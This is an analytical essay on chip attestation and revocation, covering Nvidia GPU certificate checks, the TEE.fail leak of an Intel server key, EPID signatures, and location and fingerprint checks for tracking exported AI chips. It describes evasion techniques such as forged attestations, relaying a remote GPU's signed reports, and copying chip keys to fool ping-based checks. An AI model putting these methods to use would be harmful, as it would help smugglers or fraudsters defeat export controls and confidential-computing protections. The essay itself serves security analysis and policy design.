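Nvidia describes its status service as real-time, but a verifier may save an answer and reuse it until it expires. The sample answer in Nvidia's API documentation, dated 11 September 2024, expires after exactly 24 hours. It concerns a reference-file certificate, so answers about GPUs may last for a different period.

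NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* documents a tool that saves responses to certificate revocation checks. The tool discards each response when it expires or reaches a time limit set by the verifier's operator, whichever comes first. Suppose the tool saves a "good" response at 9:00 on Monday that is valid for a day, and Nvidia revokes the GPU a minute later. The verifier could keep accepting the GPU until 9:00 on Tuesday, or until 10:00 on Monday if the operator's limit is one hour.

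Either delay is short compared with the months AACS needed or the two weeks the victim of the Oakland theft took to go to the police.

Saving answers also weakens protection against replay. An answer saved for several verifiers cannot contain the fresh nonce that each of them would otherwise send. Nvidia's Python software has an option to leave the nonce out of status queries, and the sample query in the API documentation omits it. Without a nonce, an attacker who controls the network can supply an old "good" answer until it expires.

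The delay could be longest at air-gapped sites, which have no connection to the internet. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a product for these sites called Trust Outpost, which stores status answers and reference files on the customer's premises. Customers need an agreement with Nvidia to use it. The page gives no schedule for refreshing the stored answers. If the verifier enforces a one-day expiry, somebody has to bring in new answers every day. If it accepts older answers, it will not detect a revocation until the next update. Nvidia signs each answer, so the site's operator cannot forge one, but an operator who expects a revocation can delay the update.

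The key that signs the revocation service's answers also needs protection. In the API documentation's sample, the service's signing certificate is valid for three years and is marked as not needing a revocation check. This marking is common because the service would otherwise have to confirm the status of its own certificate. But a thief who copied the signing key could sign "good" answers for revoked certificates from the same issuer until the signing certificate expired, unless Nvidia found another way to make verifiers reject it. The theft would not expose the GPUs' own keys, but verifiers could no longer rely on the service's answers to identify which GPUs to refuse.

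### What a revoked GPU can still do

Nvidia's attestation guides do not directly address whether a revoked GPU can keep computing outside confidential-computing mode, but it very likely can, given how the system works.

The verifier looks up the certificate's status without involving the GPU. Gu and colleagues describe no message from the status service to the GPU and no circuit in the GPU that would react to one. The edition of NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* that covers both its Python and C++ software describes the verifier as a tool for checking GPUs in confidential-computing mode. An owner who runs ordinary jobs does not need to use it.

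The owner also controls whether the GPU runs in confidential computing mode. Gu and colleagues found evidence that the GPU can store this setting in a small memory chip attached to it, and that a change takes effect at the next reset. The owner of a revoked GPU could therefore switch off confidential computing and keep training models. Revocation probably doesn't stop the GPU automatically, since Nvidia's advice is to stop using a revoked device.

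Revocation may not stop the GPU even in confidential-computing mode. After a successful attestation, the user chooses whether to put the GPU into its ready state. The hospital's software would presumably refuse to do so after a failed check, but the hospital controls that software. An owner with no outside customer to satisfy could ignore the failed check.

Nvidia could in principle release a driver that checks for revoked GPUs and does not run on them. Owners could avoid this by keeping an older driver. Nvidia has also publicly opposed building kill switches into its chips.

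### Who can have a GPU revoked

NVIDIA runs its certificates through NVIDIA Device Identity Services, which publishes certificate policies, root certificates and public keys. The standard outline for a certificate policy has headings for the grounds for revocation, who may request it, how long the authority has to respond, and who may request a hold. The attestation guides cover the technical side and give no procedure for a chip's owner, a court or a government to request a revocation.

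A certificate's revocation can include a reason, which Nvidia's software passes on to the verifier. The standard list of reasons includes "key compromise", which fits a copied key. It has no entry for theft or smuggling, where the key may be safe but the wrong person has the chip. The closest entry is probably "privilege withdrawn". A verifier might want to treat these cases differently, since a copied key makes every report under that identity doubtful, while a stolen GPU may still report accurately.

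Nvidia may also be able to detect some copied keys. The terms for the research and development version of its attestation services allow the company to collect a customer's internet address and identity information about the GPU. These records could show the same GPU identity in use at two distant places, although a cloud provider's network could produce that pattern even if no key had been copied.

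Outsiders cannot use the status service to find out how often Nvidia revokes GPUs, because it answers queries about particular certificates and does not provide a list or a total. A cloud customer can check the GPU it has rented, but a researcher counting revocations across the industry would need the certificate details of every GPU in the sample.

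## A leaked Intel server key and its revocation in 2025

Nvidia's revocation service reports the status of one certificate at a time, but Intel publishes its revocation lists for anyone to download. In November 2025, Intel used those lists to revoke a server key that researchers had extracted and used in public. The researchers called their attack TEE.fail, after the trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor that shields a customer's code and data from whoever runs the machine.

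Intel sells two such environments. Software Guard Extensions (SGX), introduced in 2015 according to *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023), protects part of a program. Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protects a whole virtual machine and relies on SGX's attestation system. A hospital that rents an H100 for confidential work might control it from a TDX virtual machine, and would then have to trust an Intel key as well as an Nvidia one.

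### What the researchers obtained

An Intel server's chain of certificates resembles the one on Nvidia's GPUs. Intel's root authority certifies an intermediate authority, which signs a certificate for a key that belongs to one machine. This key, which Intel calls the provisioning certification key, signs attestation keys, which sign the statements sent to verifiers.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues report extracting the machine key from a server that Intel's checks rated fully up to date. The attack requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system. The equipment, much of it second-hand, cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put a comparable set-up at about $170,000.

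The machine key let the researchers sign their own attestation keys, which they could then use to sign any statement. They forged a TDX attestation with nonsensical software fingerprints, and it still passed at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. A computer can present such a forgery without having a protected environment or even an Intel processor.

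The researchers tested the attack on copies of real services, including BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. On their copy, a malicious operator with a forged attestation could obtain the network's configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users. The Ritual engineer's essay notes that the real BuilderNet also restricts who may join and from which internet addresses, so a forged attestation alone would not have let an outsider in. Secret Network, another target, encrypts its users' transactions under one master key that all its validating machines share. The researchers obtained that key by attacking a protected program directly, without forging an attestation. Revoking a machine's certificate can't undo this, because anyone who has copied the master key can still decrypt whatever the network encrypted with it.

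Intel's announcement of 28 October, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists the affected processors as the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable and the Xeon 6. It repeats Intel's position that the products do not protect against physical attacks of this type. In *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, Goodin (2025) named several well-known companies that had given confusing or false assurances about this limit, and counted more than a dozen other organisations that had done the same. One of the companies he named was Nvidia, which had claimed that its protection covers "anyone with physical access to the servers".

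Intel told the researchers that it could not repair the weakness in existing processors with an update. Revocation can therefore disable a leaked key, but it does not make it harder for attackers to extract another from any affected server.

### Forgeries on request

The researchers set up a public bot that used the key to produce fake attestations, and supplied a sample tool for checking them, but did not publish the key. A service like this gives its users most of the benefit of a stolen key while its operator keeps the key.

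A forged attestation is a derived credential, like the processing key that Arnezami published in 2007, but it is much less reusable. Anyone who had the processing key could use it on every high-definition disc then on sale. If a verifier requires a fresh nonce, a forgery made for that nonce works only once, for that verifier, so the user has to return to the bot for another. A criminal running such a service could charge for each forgery, keep competitors from copying the key, and cut off customers who seemed likely to inform on it.

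Someone with the machine key could also sign a separate attestation key for each customer, who could then make forgeries without further help. Pirate evolution would not work, though, because all these attestation keys depend on the same machine's certificate and one revocation invalidates them all.

### From one forgery to one machine

To check an attestation, a verifier needs the machine's certificate, which identifies the machine and contains the public key that matches the machine key. Intel (2020) specifies a certificate format with a serial number and a unique identifier for the processor or platform. Certificates for servers that can hold several processors also include an identifier for the particular installation.

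A forger has to include the certificate, because the verifier needs it to connect the signature to Intel. Another machine's certificate would not work, because its public key would not match the signature. Each of the bot's forgeries therefore contained the certificate of the server whose key had leaked. Intel did not explain in its revocation notice how it identified the key, and the researchers may have told the company. But anybody could have found the certificate by requesting one forgery and reading it, whereas Arnezami's processing key could have come from any of millions of players.

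The certificate identifies a machine but not the person who leaked its key. That person could have been the owner, a technician with brief unsupervised access to the server room, or a previous owner of the processor. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, note that an Intel attestation does not by itself identify who operates the platform. They propose a separate signed statement that links a machine's identifier to a named owner.

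Some keys could also leak from Intel. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Intel SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, explain that on single-processor machines, the machine key comes from a secret in the processor's fuses, and that Intel keeps a copy of this secret to compute the public key and issue a certificate. Servers with several processors generate their platform secrets at random, often after delivery, and send a copy to Intel when they register. The certificate can record whether Intel's registration system keeps that copy. A thief who stole Intel's copies could forge attestations that seemed to come from machines nobody had tampered with, and revoking those machines' certificates would punish their owners for Intel's leak. The design that O'Gara and colleagues prefer for AI chips, in which each chip generates its own key pair, avoids this risk if the secret key never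 leaves the chip.

### Twelve days from disclosure to revocation

The researchers disclosed the attack on 28 October 2025. Intel then told everyone who verifies SGX or TDX attestations to use a revocation list dated after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November. With the updated list, a verifier should reject the bot's forgeries.

Twelve days is quick compared with the roughly three months that AACS took in 2007, but exposure should be counted from when somebody first copies the key. The researchers had extracted keys and reported the problem to Intel before they went public. A criminal who had copied a key could have used it during that time without anyone knowing that it had leaked.

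The revocation also took effect only for verifiers that had downloaded the new list. Intel's current system encourages verifiers to keep copies. Johnson and colleagues describe an arrangement in which most cloud providers download machine certificates in bulk and serve them from a local store, so their servers don't need to contact Intel while running. Intel's *Infrastructure setup* guide tells operators to set up a caching service, which can also hold the revocation lists. This keeps attestation working if Intel's service is down, but the verifier will miss new revocations unless the local copy is refreshed.

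The bot's own checking tool had this problem. It came in a zip file with a saved revocation list, and Intel warned that the tool would keep passing the forgeries because nobody had refreshed the list. Similarly, a business whose verifier had saved the list on 8 November and refreshed it weekly would have accepted forgeries from the revoked machine until 15 November.

Intel signs each list and states when the next update is due, so a verifier with an accurate clock can refuse a list once that date has passed. An attacker who controls the cache cannot remove an entry without invalidating the signature, but can keep supplying the old list until that date. A nonce cannot prevent this because Intel issues the same file to everyone. The Nvidia service can include a verifier's nonce in its response, but then the verifier has to be online for every check.

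Outsiders can count the entries on a published revocation list and watch it change, so they would learn how many certificates Intel had revoked, though not who owned the machines.

### Forgeries that never reach Intel

The bot was a very easy case for Intel because the researchers announced it, its output was fake by definition, and anyone could ask for a sample. Someone who used a copied key privately would give investigators none of these advantages.

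Suppose a company claims to rent out confidential computing but uses one leaked key to attest unprotected servers. Its customers receive valid signatures, the expected software fingerprints and a certificate that Intel has not revoked. Each attestation identifies the compromised machine, but nobody has a reason to look that machine up. The customers check the attestations with saved data, so Intel never sees them. The certificate is valid for about seven years, and the fraud could continue until it expires unless someone noticed another sign of it.

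Such signs are easier to see when records from many customers can be compared. One customer would see nothing odd in a single certificate, but an investigator with access to the records of fifty customers might find the same certificate attesting fifty machines at once. Intel asks anyone who suspects misuse of a genuine attestation key to report it to the company's security team, so it depends on verifiers to notice the misuse.

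A seller of forgeries must also choose between reach and secrecy, because any new customer might be an investigator, and a single purchase is enough to identify the certificate and get it revoked. The seller could limit the damage by using a different key for each group of customers, much as SlySoft apparently kept a spare player key in reserve. The equipment is reusable, so getting another key requires little more than access to another server. Private forgers therefore have a good chance of outlasting revocation, particularly if they own the servers and can practise on them.

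Goodin raises the possibility that a government could order a cloud company to attack servers in the company's own data centre. Neither the government nor the company would have any interest in sending the resulting forgeries to Intel.

### What the owner of the server can do

An owner who learns of a leak needs a new machine key and also needs Intel to revoke the old certificate. Once Intel revokes it, the server can't pass attestation until the owner replaces the key, although it can presumably still run ordinary programs. If the owner replaces the key without telling Intel, the thief can keep using the old one.

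In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's support forum, Elod asked what recovery procedures Intel supports. Elod was particularly worried about second-hand processors. A previous owner could extract a key, sell the processor and wait months or years before using the key, and the buyer would see no sign of trouble until Intel revoked the certificate.

On servers that generate their platform keys at random, the owner can do what Intel calls an SGX factory reset, which discards the keys and creates new ones. The owner then registers the new keys with Intel, whose registration service checks that the processors are genuine and in good standing before issuing new certificates. This gives the server a new identity and can save the owner from having to buy another machine. The reset does not fix the weakness that allowed the leak, so anyone who gets access to the server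 again can extract the new key too. Elod asked whether a reset followed by an inspection and a locked enclosure would be enough. That would protect against the use of a key extracted before installation, provided that the buyer did the reset after taking possession and then controlled access to the server.

### GPU attestations from another computer

The researchers also used the forged Intel attestations to defeat checks on Nvidia GPUs, without extracting any GPU's key. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that attacking the server's main processor was enough, because Nvidia's confidential computing relies on a protected virtual machine on that processor.

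The researchers attacked dstack, a set of tools for running applications in TDX virtual machines, including ones with Nvidia GPUs. An honest server gives the user an Intel attestation for the virtual machine and an Nvidia attestation for the GPU. The researchers supplied a forged Intel attestation and a genuine Nvidia one from a GPU in a different computer, and the user's checks accepted that GPU as the user's own. They did this with two applications, one for running programming notebooks and one for chatting with a language model, and both passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any protection.

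According to Goodin, this worked because Nvidia's GPUs do not tie their attestation reports to the virtual machine they serve. The weakness affects the H100 and H200 and the newer B100 and B200. A nonce doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker can forward the user's nonce to the distant GPU and return its signed report, which is fresh and correct but describes a GPU that the user's data will never reach.

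If the hospital from the Nvidia example used such a server, both attestations would pass and its patient records would go to an unprotected machine. The hospital's verifier would find nothing wrong with the GPU's certificate, because nobody has copied the GPU's key and the GPU's attestation is accurate.

Revoking the GPU's certificate would be a poor remedy because the attacker could borrow an attestation from another GPU the next day, perhaps by renting one for an hour. The revoked GPU might also belong to a cloud company that had done nothing wrong, and confidential-computing customers would then reject it. Revoking the leaked Intel key stops forgeries made with that key, but an attacker with a second Intel key can repeat the procedure with the same GPU.

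For a lasting repair, the GPU's signed report would have to identify the virtual machine the GPU is attached to, so that the verifier could check that both attestations describe the same system. The verifier would still need a trustworthy attestation from the main processor. Otherwise, an attacker could rent a virtual machine with a real GPU, copy the machine's identifying details into a forged Intel attestation, and present the two attestations as coming from another server. Nvidia responded at the time that physical controls, along with protections such as TDX, reduce the risk. Several of the affected networks began admitting only machines on approved lists.

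The researchers used borrowed attestations to fake ownership of GPUs. Besides putting customers' data at risk, this technique could fool a regulator who counted AI chips by their attestations. If a data centre relayed the regulator's nonces to H100s it had smuggled abroad, a revocation list would not help until the regulator discovered by other means that the chips had moved.

### Signatures that hid the machine

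Tracing the bot's key was easy because Intel's newer system identifies the machine in every attestation. Ernie Brickell and Jiangtao Li of Intel designed its earlier system, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), to let a device prove that it was genuine without revealing which device it was. A later article, also called *Enhanced Privacy ID*, explains that this was done because a verifier can use a device's certificate to track the device and its activities. This was a serious concern for SGX because Intel first sold it in personal computers, and online services could use a laptop's certificate to track its owner from one service to another.

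EPID is a group signature scheme. Each device in a group has its own secret key, and one public key verifies every device's signatures. The verifier learns that some member of the group signed but cannot tell whether two signatures came from the same member.

This complicates revocation, because a signature contains no serial number to look up. *Enhanced Privacy ID* (Brickell and Li, 2007) describes an earlier anonymous attestation scheme that, without giving up some anonymity, could revoke a device only if someone had extracted its key and published it widely enough for verifiers to obtain it. A thief who kept the key and handed out only signatures, as the TEE.fail bot did, would have been safe from revocation.

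EPID therefore has one revocation list for leaked keys and another for signatures. The mechanism is easiest to see with small numbers. Each signature includes a pair of numbers: a base, and the result of raising that base to the power of the device's secret and taking the remainder after division by a fixed prime. Let the prime be 23 and the device's secret be 7. With a base of 3, the result is 2, because 3⁷ is 2,187, which leaves a remainder of 2. With a base of 4, the result is 8. The pairs (3, 2) and (4, 8) come from the same device, but a verifier who does not know the secret cannot tell. (With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret by trial. Real systems use numbers far too large for that.)

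If the secret 7 leaks and somebody publishes it, the issuer puts it on the key list. A verifier that receives the pair (4, 8) raises 4 to the power of 7, gets 8, and rejects the signature. The same check identifies every signature the key has ever made, including old ones the verifier has kept, so publishing the key also exposes the device's past activity.

If investigators don't have the compromised key but do have a signature they know was made with it, the issuer can put that signature on the other list. Brickell and Li present this as the addition that distinguishes EPID in *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation*. Suppose the bad signature contained the pair (3, 2). Every device must now prove, without revealing its secret, that raising 3 to the power of its secret and dividing by 23 does not leave a remainder of 2. A device with the secret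 5 can prove this, since 3⁵ leaves 13. The device with the secret 7 cannot, since 3⁷ leaves 2, so verifiers will reject its new signatures even though nobody has learned its secret or its identity.

Each entry added to the signature list makes more work for honest devices as well as for the verifier. If the list has 1,000 entries, a device has to produce 1,000 proofs each time it signs, and the verifier has to check them all. If the key list has 1,000 leaked keys, the verifier does 1,000 short calculations, but the devices do no extra work. Looking up a serial number on a certificate revocation list takes almost no time, however long the list is. When the proofs become too slow, an EPID issuer can revoke the whole group and move its honest members to a new one.

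Each device also needs the current signature revocation list before it can sign. According to Intel's *What Is the Purpose of Retrieving the Signature Revocation List*, a service that wanted an attestation requested the list for the machine's group from Intel, then asked Intel to check the finished attestation.

### Privacy against tracing

Had the TEE.fail bot used an EPID key, Intel could still have stopped it. It could have requested one forgery and put the signature on the list, and the bot's later forgeries would have failed. But it would not have known which machine had leaked the key, and so could not have warned the owner or looked for other keys from the same source. The difference grows when the evidence is less tidy:

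| What investigators have | With machine certificates | With EPID |
|---|---|---|
| The leaked key | They revoke the matching certificate | They add the key to the key list |
| One forged attestation | They read the certificate and revoke it | They add the signature to the signature list |
| 1,000 saved forgeries made with five keys | They find five certificates to revoke | They cannot sort the forgeries by key |
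| Two attestations from distant cities | They can see whether one identity made both | They cannot tell |

With the 1,000 saved forgeries, investigators could list one signature, obtain a new forgery that still passed, and list that too. Five rounds would disable all five keys, but only if the forger kept supplying samples. If police had seized the forgeries from a smuggler's computer and could get no more, the issuer would have to list all 1,000 to be sure of disabling the five keys, which would create more work for honest devices.

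EPID also lets a device derive its base from the verifier's name instead of choosing it at random. In the small example, if a verifier's name always gives the base 3, the device with the secret 7 always answers 2. That verifier can recognise the device when it returns and refuse it if it misbehaves. Another verifier, whose name gives a different base, gets an answer it cannot connect to the first. For AI chips, a regulator could recognise each chip under a lasting pseudonym without letting cloud customers compare answers to find out whether they had rented the same chip. The regulator could see the same pseudonym used in two cities, but would need a separate record to connect it to an owner.

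Anonymity matters less for data-centre chips than for laptops, since data-centre chips usually belong to companies and don't travel with a person. Still, Bronk and colleagues warn that the identifier in Intel's attestations can be used to track a platform, and a rival who collected these identifiers could estimate how many servers a company runs. A factory reset limits this tracking by giving the server a new identifier, but it also breaks the record that an investigator would want to follow. Only a party that can still recognise the server's processors, such as Intel's registration service, can link the new identifier to the old one.

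Intel's two systems also differed in who could see misuse. Sharemind's *Intel SGX Remote Attestation* explains that with EPID, a verifier had to ask an Intel service whether each attestation was valid. Intel could apply a revocation at once, without waiting for verifiers to refresh their lists, but the signatures did not reveal which machine had made them. Certificates make the machines identifiable, but verifiers can work from saved data and Intel no longer sees the attestations. Nvidia combines per-chip certificates with an online service, which avoids both problems, but its customers' queries can show Nvidia which GPUs they are checking and when.

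## Detecting a copied chip identity: location checks and hardware fingerprints

Suppose a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, buys an H100 on condition that the chip stays in the country. The owner extracts the chip's secret key, loads it onto an ordinary computer in the same server room, and ships the H100 to Shenzhen. Whenever a regulator's server sends the chip a nonce, the computer signs it correctly. Intel had a public bot to examine after TEE.fail, but here nobody publishes the key, sells forgeries or reports a theft, so nobody knows that the key should be revoked.

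### Signs of a second device

An issuer that renews chip licences, or a regulator that collects attestations, can look for several signs that two devices share an identity.

| Sign | Why it suggests a copy | How a careful cheat avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers at once | One chip cannot be in two places | Lets only one device answer |
| Impossible travel | Replies come from distant cities minutes apart | Keeps the answering device in one city |
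| Odd request rate | One identity asks for more licences than one chip could use | Keeps total requests within one chip's normal use |
| Chip missing at inspection | The device that answers is not the registered chip | Leaves a convincing replica in the rack |

The first three signs appear only if both devices communicate with the issuer. A thief who copies someone else's key risks detection because the honest owner's chip keeps communicating too. An owner who copies their own chip's key controls both devices and can stop one of them from contacting the issuer. Even a licensing system might not expose this owner. The computer in Johor needs no licences itself, so it can request the H100's licences at the normal rate and forward them to Shenzhen.

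*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes data centre inspections that governments could start immediately. International inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to check that declared chips stay there. Counting alone would not expose non-working replicas like those in the Southeast Asian smuggling case, and a signed nonce would not expose a replica that contains a copied key. To catch a replica with a copied key, an inspector could disconnect the machine from the network and give it a calculation that only a real H100 could finish in the time allowed.

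Machines can also check on one another between visits. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes neighbour checks, in which nearby machines confirm that they are still together, so a cheat has to move the whole group. An owner who had copied every key in the group might still evade these checks by leaving decoys behind.

### Timing a signed reply

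Ping-based location checks use the time a chip takes to answer a message to estimate how far away it is. Brass and Aarne proposed them for AI chips in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They considered the method much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. GPS also works poorly inside data centres, as AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains.

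A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock. The chip signs the nonce and sends it back. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go out and back, so each millisecond of delay allows a distance of at most 100 km:

greatest distance = ½ × delay × 200 km per millisecond

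Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, used this formula to locate a rented machine with a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. The delay to the nearest server was 0.79 milliseconds, so the machine could be no more than 79 km from it. Measurements from 168 servers placed the machine within 44 km of the data centre the provider had named and ruled out all eleven decoy locations. They discarded the result from another server because its delay was physically impossible for its registered location. A regulator would therefore have to be sure of the locations of its own landmark servers.

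The formula assumes that messages travel by fibre. Radio signals travel about 50% faster, so a cheater with a private radio link could be up to 118 km away and still answer in 0.79 milliseconds.

Precision depends mostly on how close the nearest landmark is. In another of Alpay and Alpay's tests, on a machine said to be in Sofia, the most informative delay was about 32 milliseconds. The machine could therefore have been anywhere within 3,168 km of the landmark, a radius too wide to rule out Reykjavik.

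A reply from the chip in Johor should reach a landmark in Singapore within a millisecond or two. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The owner can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows. A slow reply does not prove that the chip has moved, since network congestion can also cause delays. However, AI Frontiers notes that added delay leaves a suspiciously wide area in which the chip could be located, which is a reason to investigate.

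The location check works only while the key stays in the H100. If the owner ships the chip to Shenzhen with its key and leaves a computer in Johor to relay messages, each nonce has to travel to Shenzhen and back, and the extra 26 milliseconds reveals that the chip has moved. If the owner copies the key to the computer in Johor, that computer can sign the nonce itself and answer on time, so the server locates the computer instead of the H100. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) points out that current proposals are open to this attack because they identify chips by stored keys.

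Timing is more useful against a thief who copies the key of a chip that stays in service. Suppose landmarks in Singapore and Frankfurt send challenges a few seconds apart, and each gets a valid reply signed with the same key within 5 milliseconds. Each signer must be within 500 km of its landmark by fibre, and the two cities are about 10,000 km apart, so two devices must hold the key. These replies are much better evidence of copying than two distant internet addresses.

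### CSET's assessment of location checks

The fullest study of whether such a system would be worth building is *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University. The study assesses whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only ping-based checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. Inspections by mail or video, inventory software, GPS, and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to all fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

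To compare the two methods that passed, the team simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would detect. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any scenario. CSET describes the cost of a ping-based system as "feasible but non-trivial". Part of that cost would be for landmark servers. The system would need between 39 and 500 of them, according to CSET figures cited in R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*.

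CSET expects ping-based checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that they have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. Copied keys are one reason for caution, though they are probably not a problem with most of today's smugglers. The tricks alleged in the Southeast Asian case were far cruder than extracting a key from an H100. Each chip also has its own key, so a smuggler would have to repeat the extraction for every chip. By one estimate that Tavenner cites, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Few smugglers could have extracted that many keys, but a government might manage it for a few thousand chips it wanted to hide.

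Ping-based checks also cannot locate a chip packed in a crate, because it cannot respond. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar finds that the available methods give little visibility during shipping and storage. Like CSET, Avellar would use ping-based checks first and send inspectors when the results look wrong.

The chip also needs a way to sign its replies, and CSET considered using ordinary software, firmware or new circuits. Software is the cheapest and least secure option. New circuits are the most secure, but nobody can add them to chips already sold. CSET chose firmware as a compromise, although some export-controlled chips lack the security hardware the firmware needs.

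Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, objects that this would add a network path to the most protected part of the chip and so endanger the data it protects. He also argues that attackers could overload the landmark servers or manipulate network delays. His concern about the servers is reasonable, since an outage could make thousands of legitimate chips look missing. The danger to the chip depends on the design. Nvidia's GPUs already sign nonces that software on the host computer passes to them, and a location check could use the same route without giving the GPU its own network connection. It would still add code to sensitive firmware, and any fault in that code could affect every chip that runs it.

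CSET recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and for reporting any chip that is somewhere else. That body could be the chip designers, a trusted third party, or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls. CSET prefers that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. It would let companies choose their own methods during a testing period, after which BIS could require whichever had worked best.

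According to Slashdot's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech*, Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional location software, first for Blackwell GPUs, that measures delays to servers run by Nvidia. The seller of the chips would therefore be checking up on its own customers.

The software also bears on a dispute over whether the location checks in the proposed Chip Security Act are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could do it. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Its software is better evidence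 that timing a chip's replies is feasible than a private conversation is, but the software does not solve the problem of copied keys.

### Identifying a GPU by its physical traits

A verifier could instead recognise a chip by traits that its owner cannot copy. Chips of the same model differ slightly in speed because manufacturing is never perfectly uniform. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) showed that a website could use these differences to tell apart GPUs of the same model and so track their users. The website has the GPU draw several points in parallel, gives one of its processing units a slow calculation, and times the whole batch. Repeating this with different units shows how fast each one is.

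Tee and Happel developed a fingerprint for data-centre GPUs and tested it on the H200, which has 132 processing blocks. Their program makes the blocks race to increase a shared counter, and each block records the number it gets. The order in which the blocks reach the counter varies from chip to chip. The numbers recorded over many rounds form the fingerprint.

If each chip had only one fingerprint, an owner could record it once and replay it from anywhere. The verifier therefore sends a seed, a number that determines which part of each block joins a round and how long that part waits, so each seed produces a different fingerprint. The manufacturer would record fingerprints for many seeds before selling the chip. The landmark server would later send an unused seed, time the chip's answer and compare the answer with the recorded fingerprint.

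Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s from a cloud marketplace and ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. They treated eight of every ten runs as the manufacturer's record and the other two as later checks. A single check matched the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When they made two checks and kept the closer match, they identified the right GPU every time, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

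These percentages measure how often the closest of 24 recorded GPUs was the right one. A regulator would usually know which chip it was addressing and would need a cut-off for deciding whether the answer was close enough to that chip's record. Runs on the same GPU occasionally differed a good deal, so a strict cut-off would raise false alarms against honest owners, while a loose one would let some decoys through.

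Tee and Happel acknowledge that they have not tested the method on large fleets. They also do not know whether a fingerprint survives years of use, transport, loss of power or changes in temperature. Alpay and Alpay provide some encouraging evidence from a different trait, the time each processing block takes to reach memory. The pattern on one consumer GPU hardly changed during six hours at full load, but six hours is a tiny part of a chip's working life. Their program also distinguished two GPUs with 100% accuracy, but these were different products with different numbers of processing blocks. As Alpay and Alpay recognise, this result alone does not show that the method can distinguish two chips of the same model.

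A cheat might also be able to imitate a chip's fingerprint. Before shipping the H100 to Shenzhen, its owner could run the program with millions of seeds and train a model to predict the answers for other seeds. Nobody has shown whether this would work on an H200. Tee and Happel suggest developing several fingerprint programs, so that a cheat who can imitate one might still be caught by another. The manufacturer would need to record fingerprints with all of these programs before selling the chip, because a program invented later would have no original fingerprint for comparison.

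A fingerprint also takes much longer to compute than a signature. Each of Tee and Happel's runs took about 2.9 seconds, while the round trip between Singapore and Shenzhen can take as little as 26 milliseconds. An owner who made the program run 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a distance of 2,900 km. Tee and Happel recognise that overclocking, which means running a chip above its normal speed, could gain this much time. Shorter tests would reduce the time an owner could gain, provided that they still gave a recognisable fingerprint.

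Measuring location separately avoids the long calculation but makes the relay possible again. Alpay and Alpay argue that a fingerprint prevents a proxy from answering for a distant GPU. In their B200 test, however, the servers timed replies from a network port on the host computer, and those replies did not depend on the GPU's fingerprint. A computer in Johor could answer those pings while forwarding the fingerprint test to a GPU in Shenzhen.

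Fingerprinting would also add work for the manufacturer. A daily check for five years needs 1,825 unused seeds. At eight recorded runs per seed, as in the experiment, the manufacturer would have to run each chip for almost twelve hours before selling it. Weekly checks would reduce this to less than two hours. The records would have to stay secret, because anyone who stole them could look up the right answers without having the chip. Intel's stored copies of processor secrets pose a similar danger, but after a theft of fingerprints, a manufacturer with trusted access to the chip could recover by recording fingerprints for new seeds.

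### Lists of approved machines

The approved lists that some networks adopted after TEE.fail need no new measurements. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) uses "Proof of Cloud" as a general name for cryptographic proof that a confidential program is running on hardware in a known provider's infrastructure.

One version uses Intel's proposed ownership endorsements, in which the provider vouches for each machine in its fleet. If someone extracts a key from a server in a basement, forgeries made with that key will fail because no provider has vouched for the server. Flashbots, which helps run BuilderNet, has designed a more demanding version. It also uses a separate security chip to check the host computer's software, and it limits response times to make relays easier to detect.

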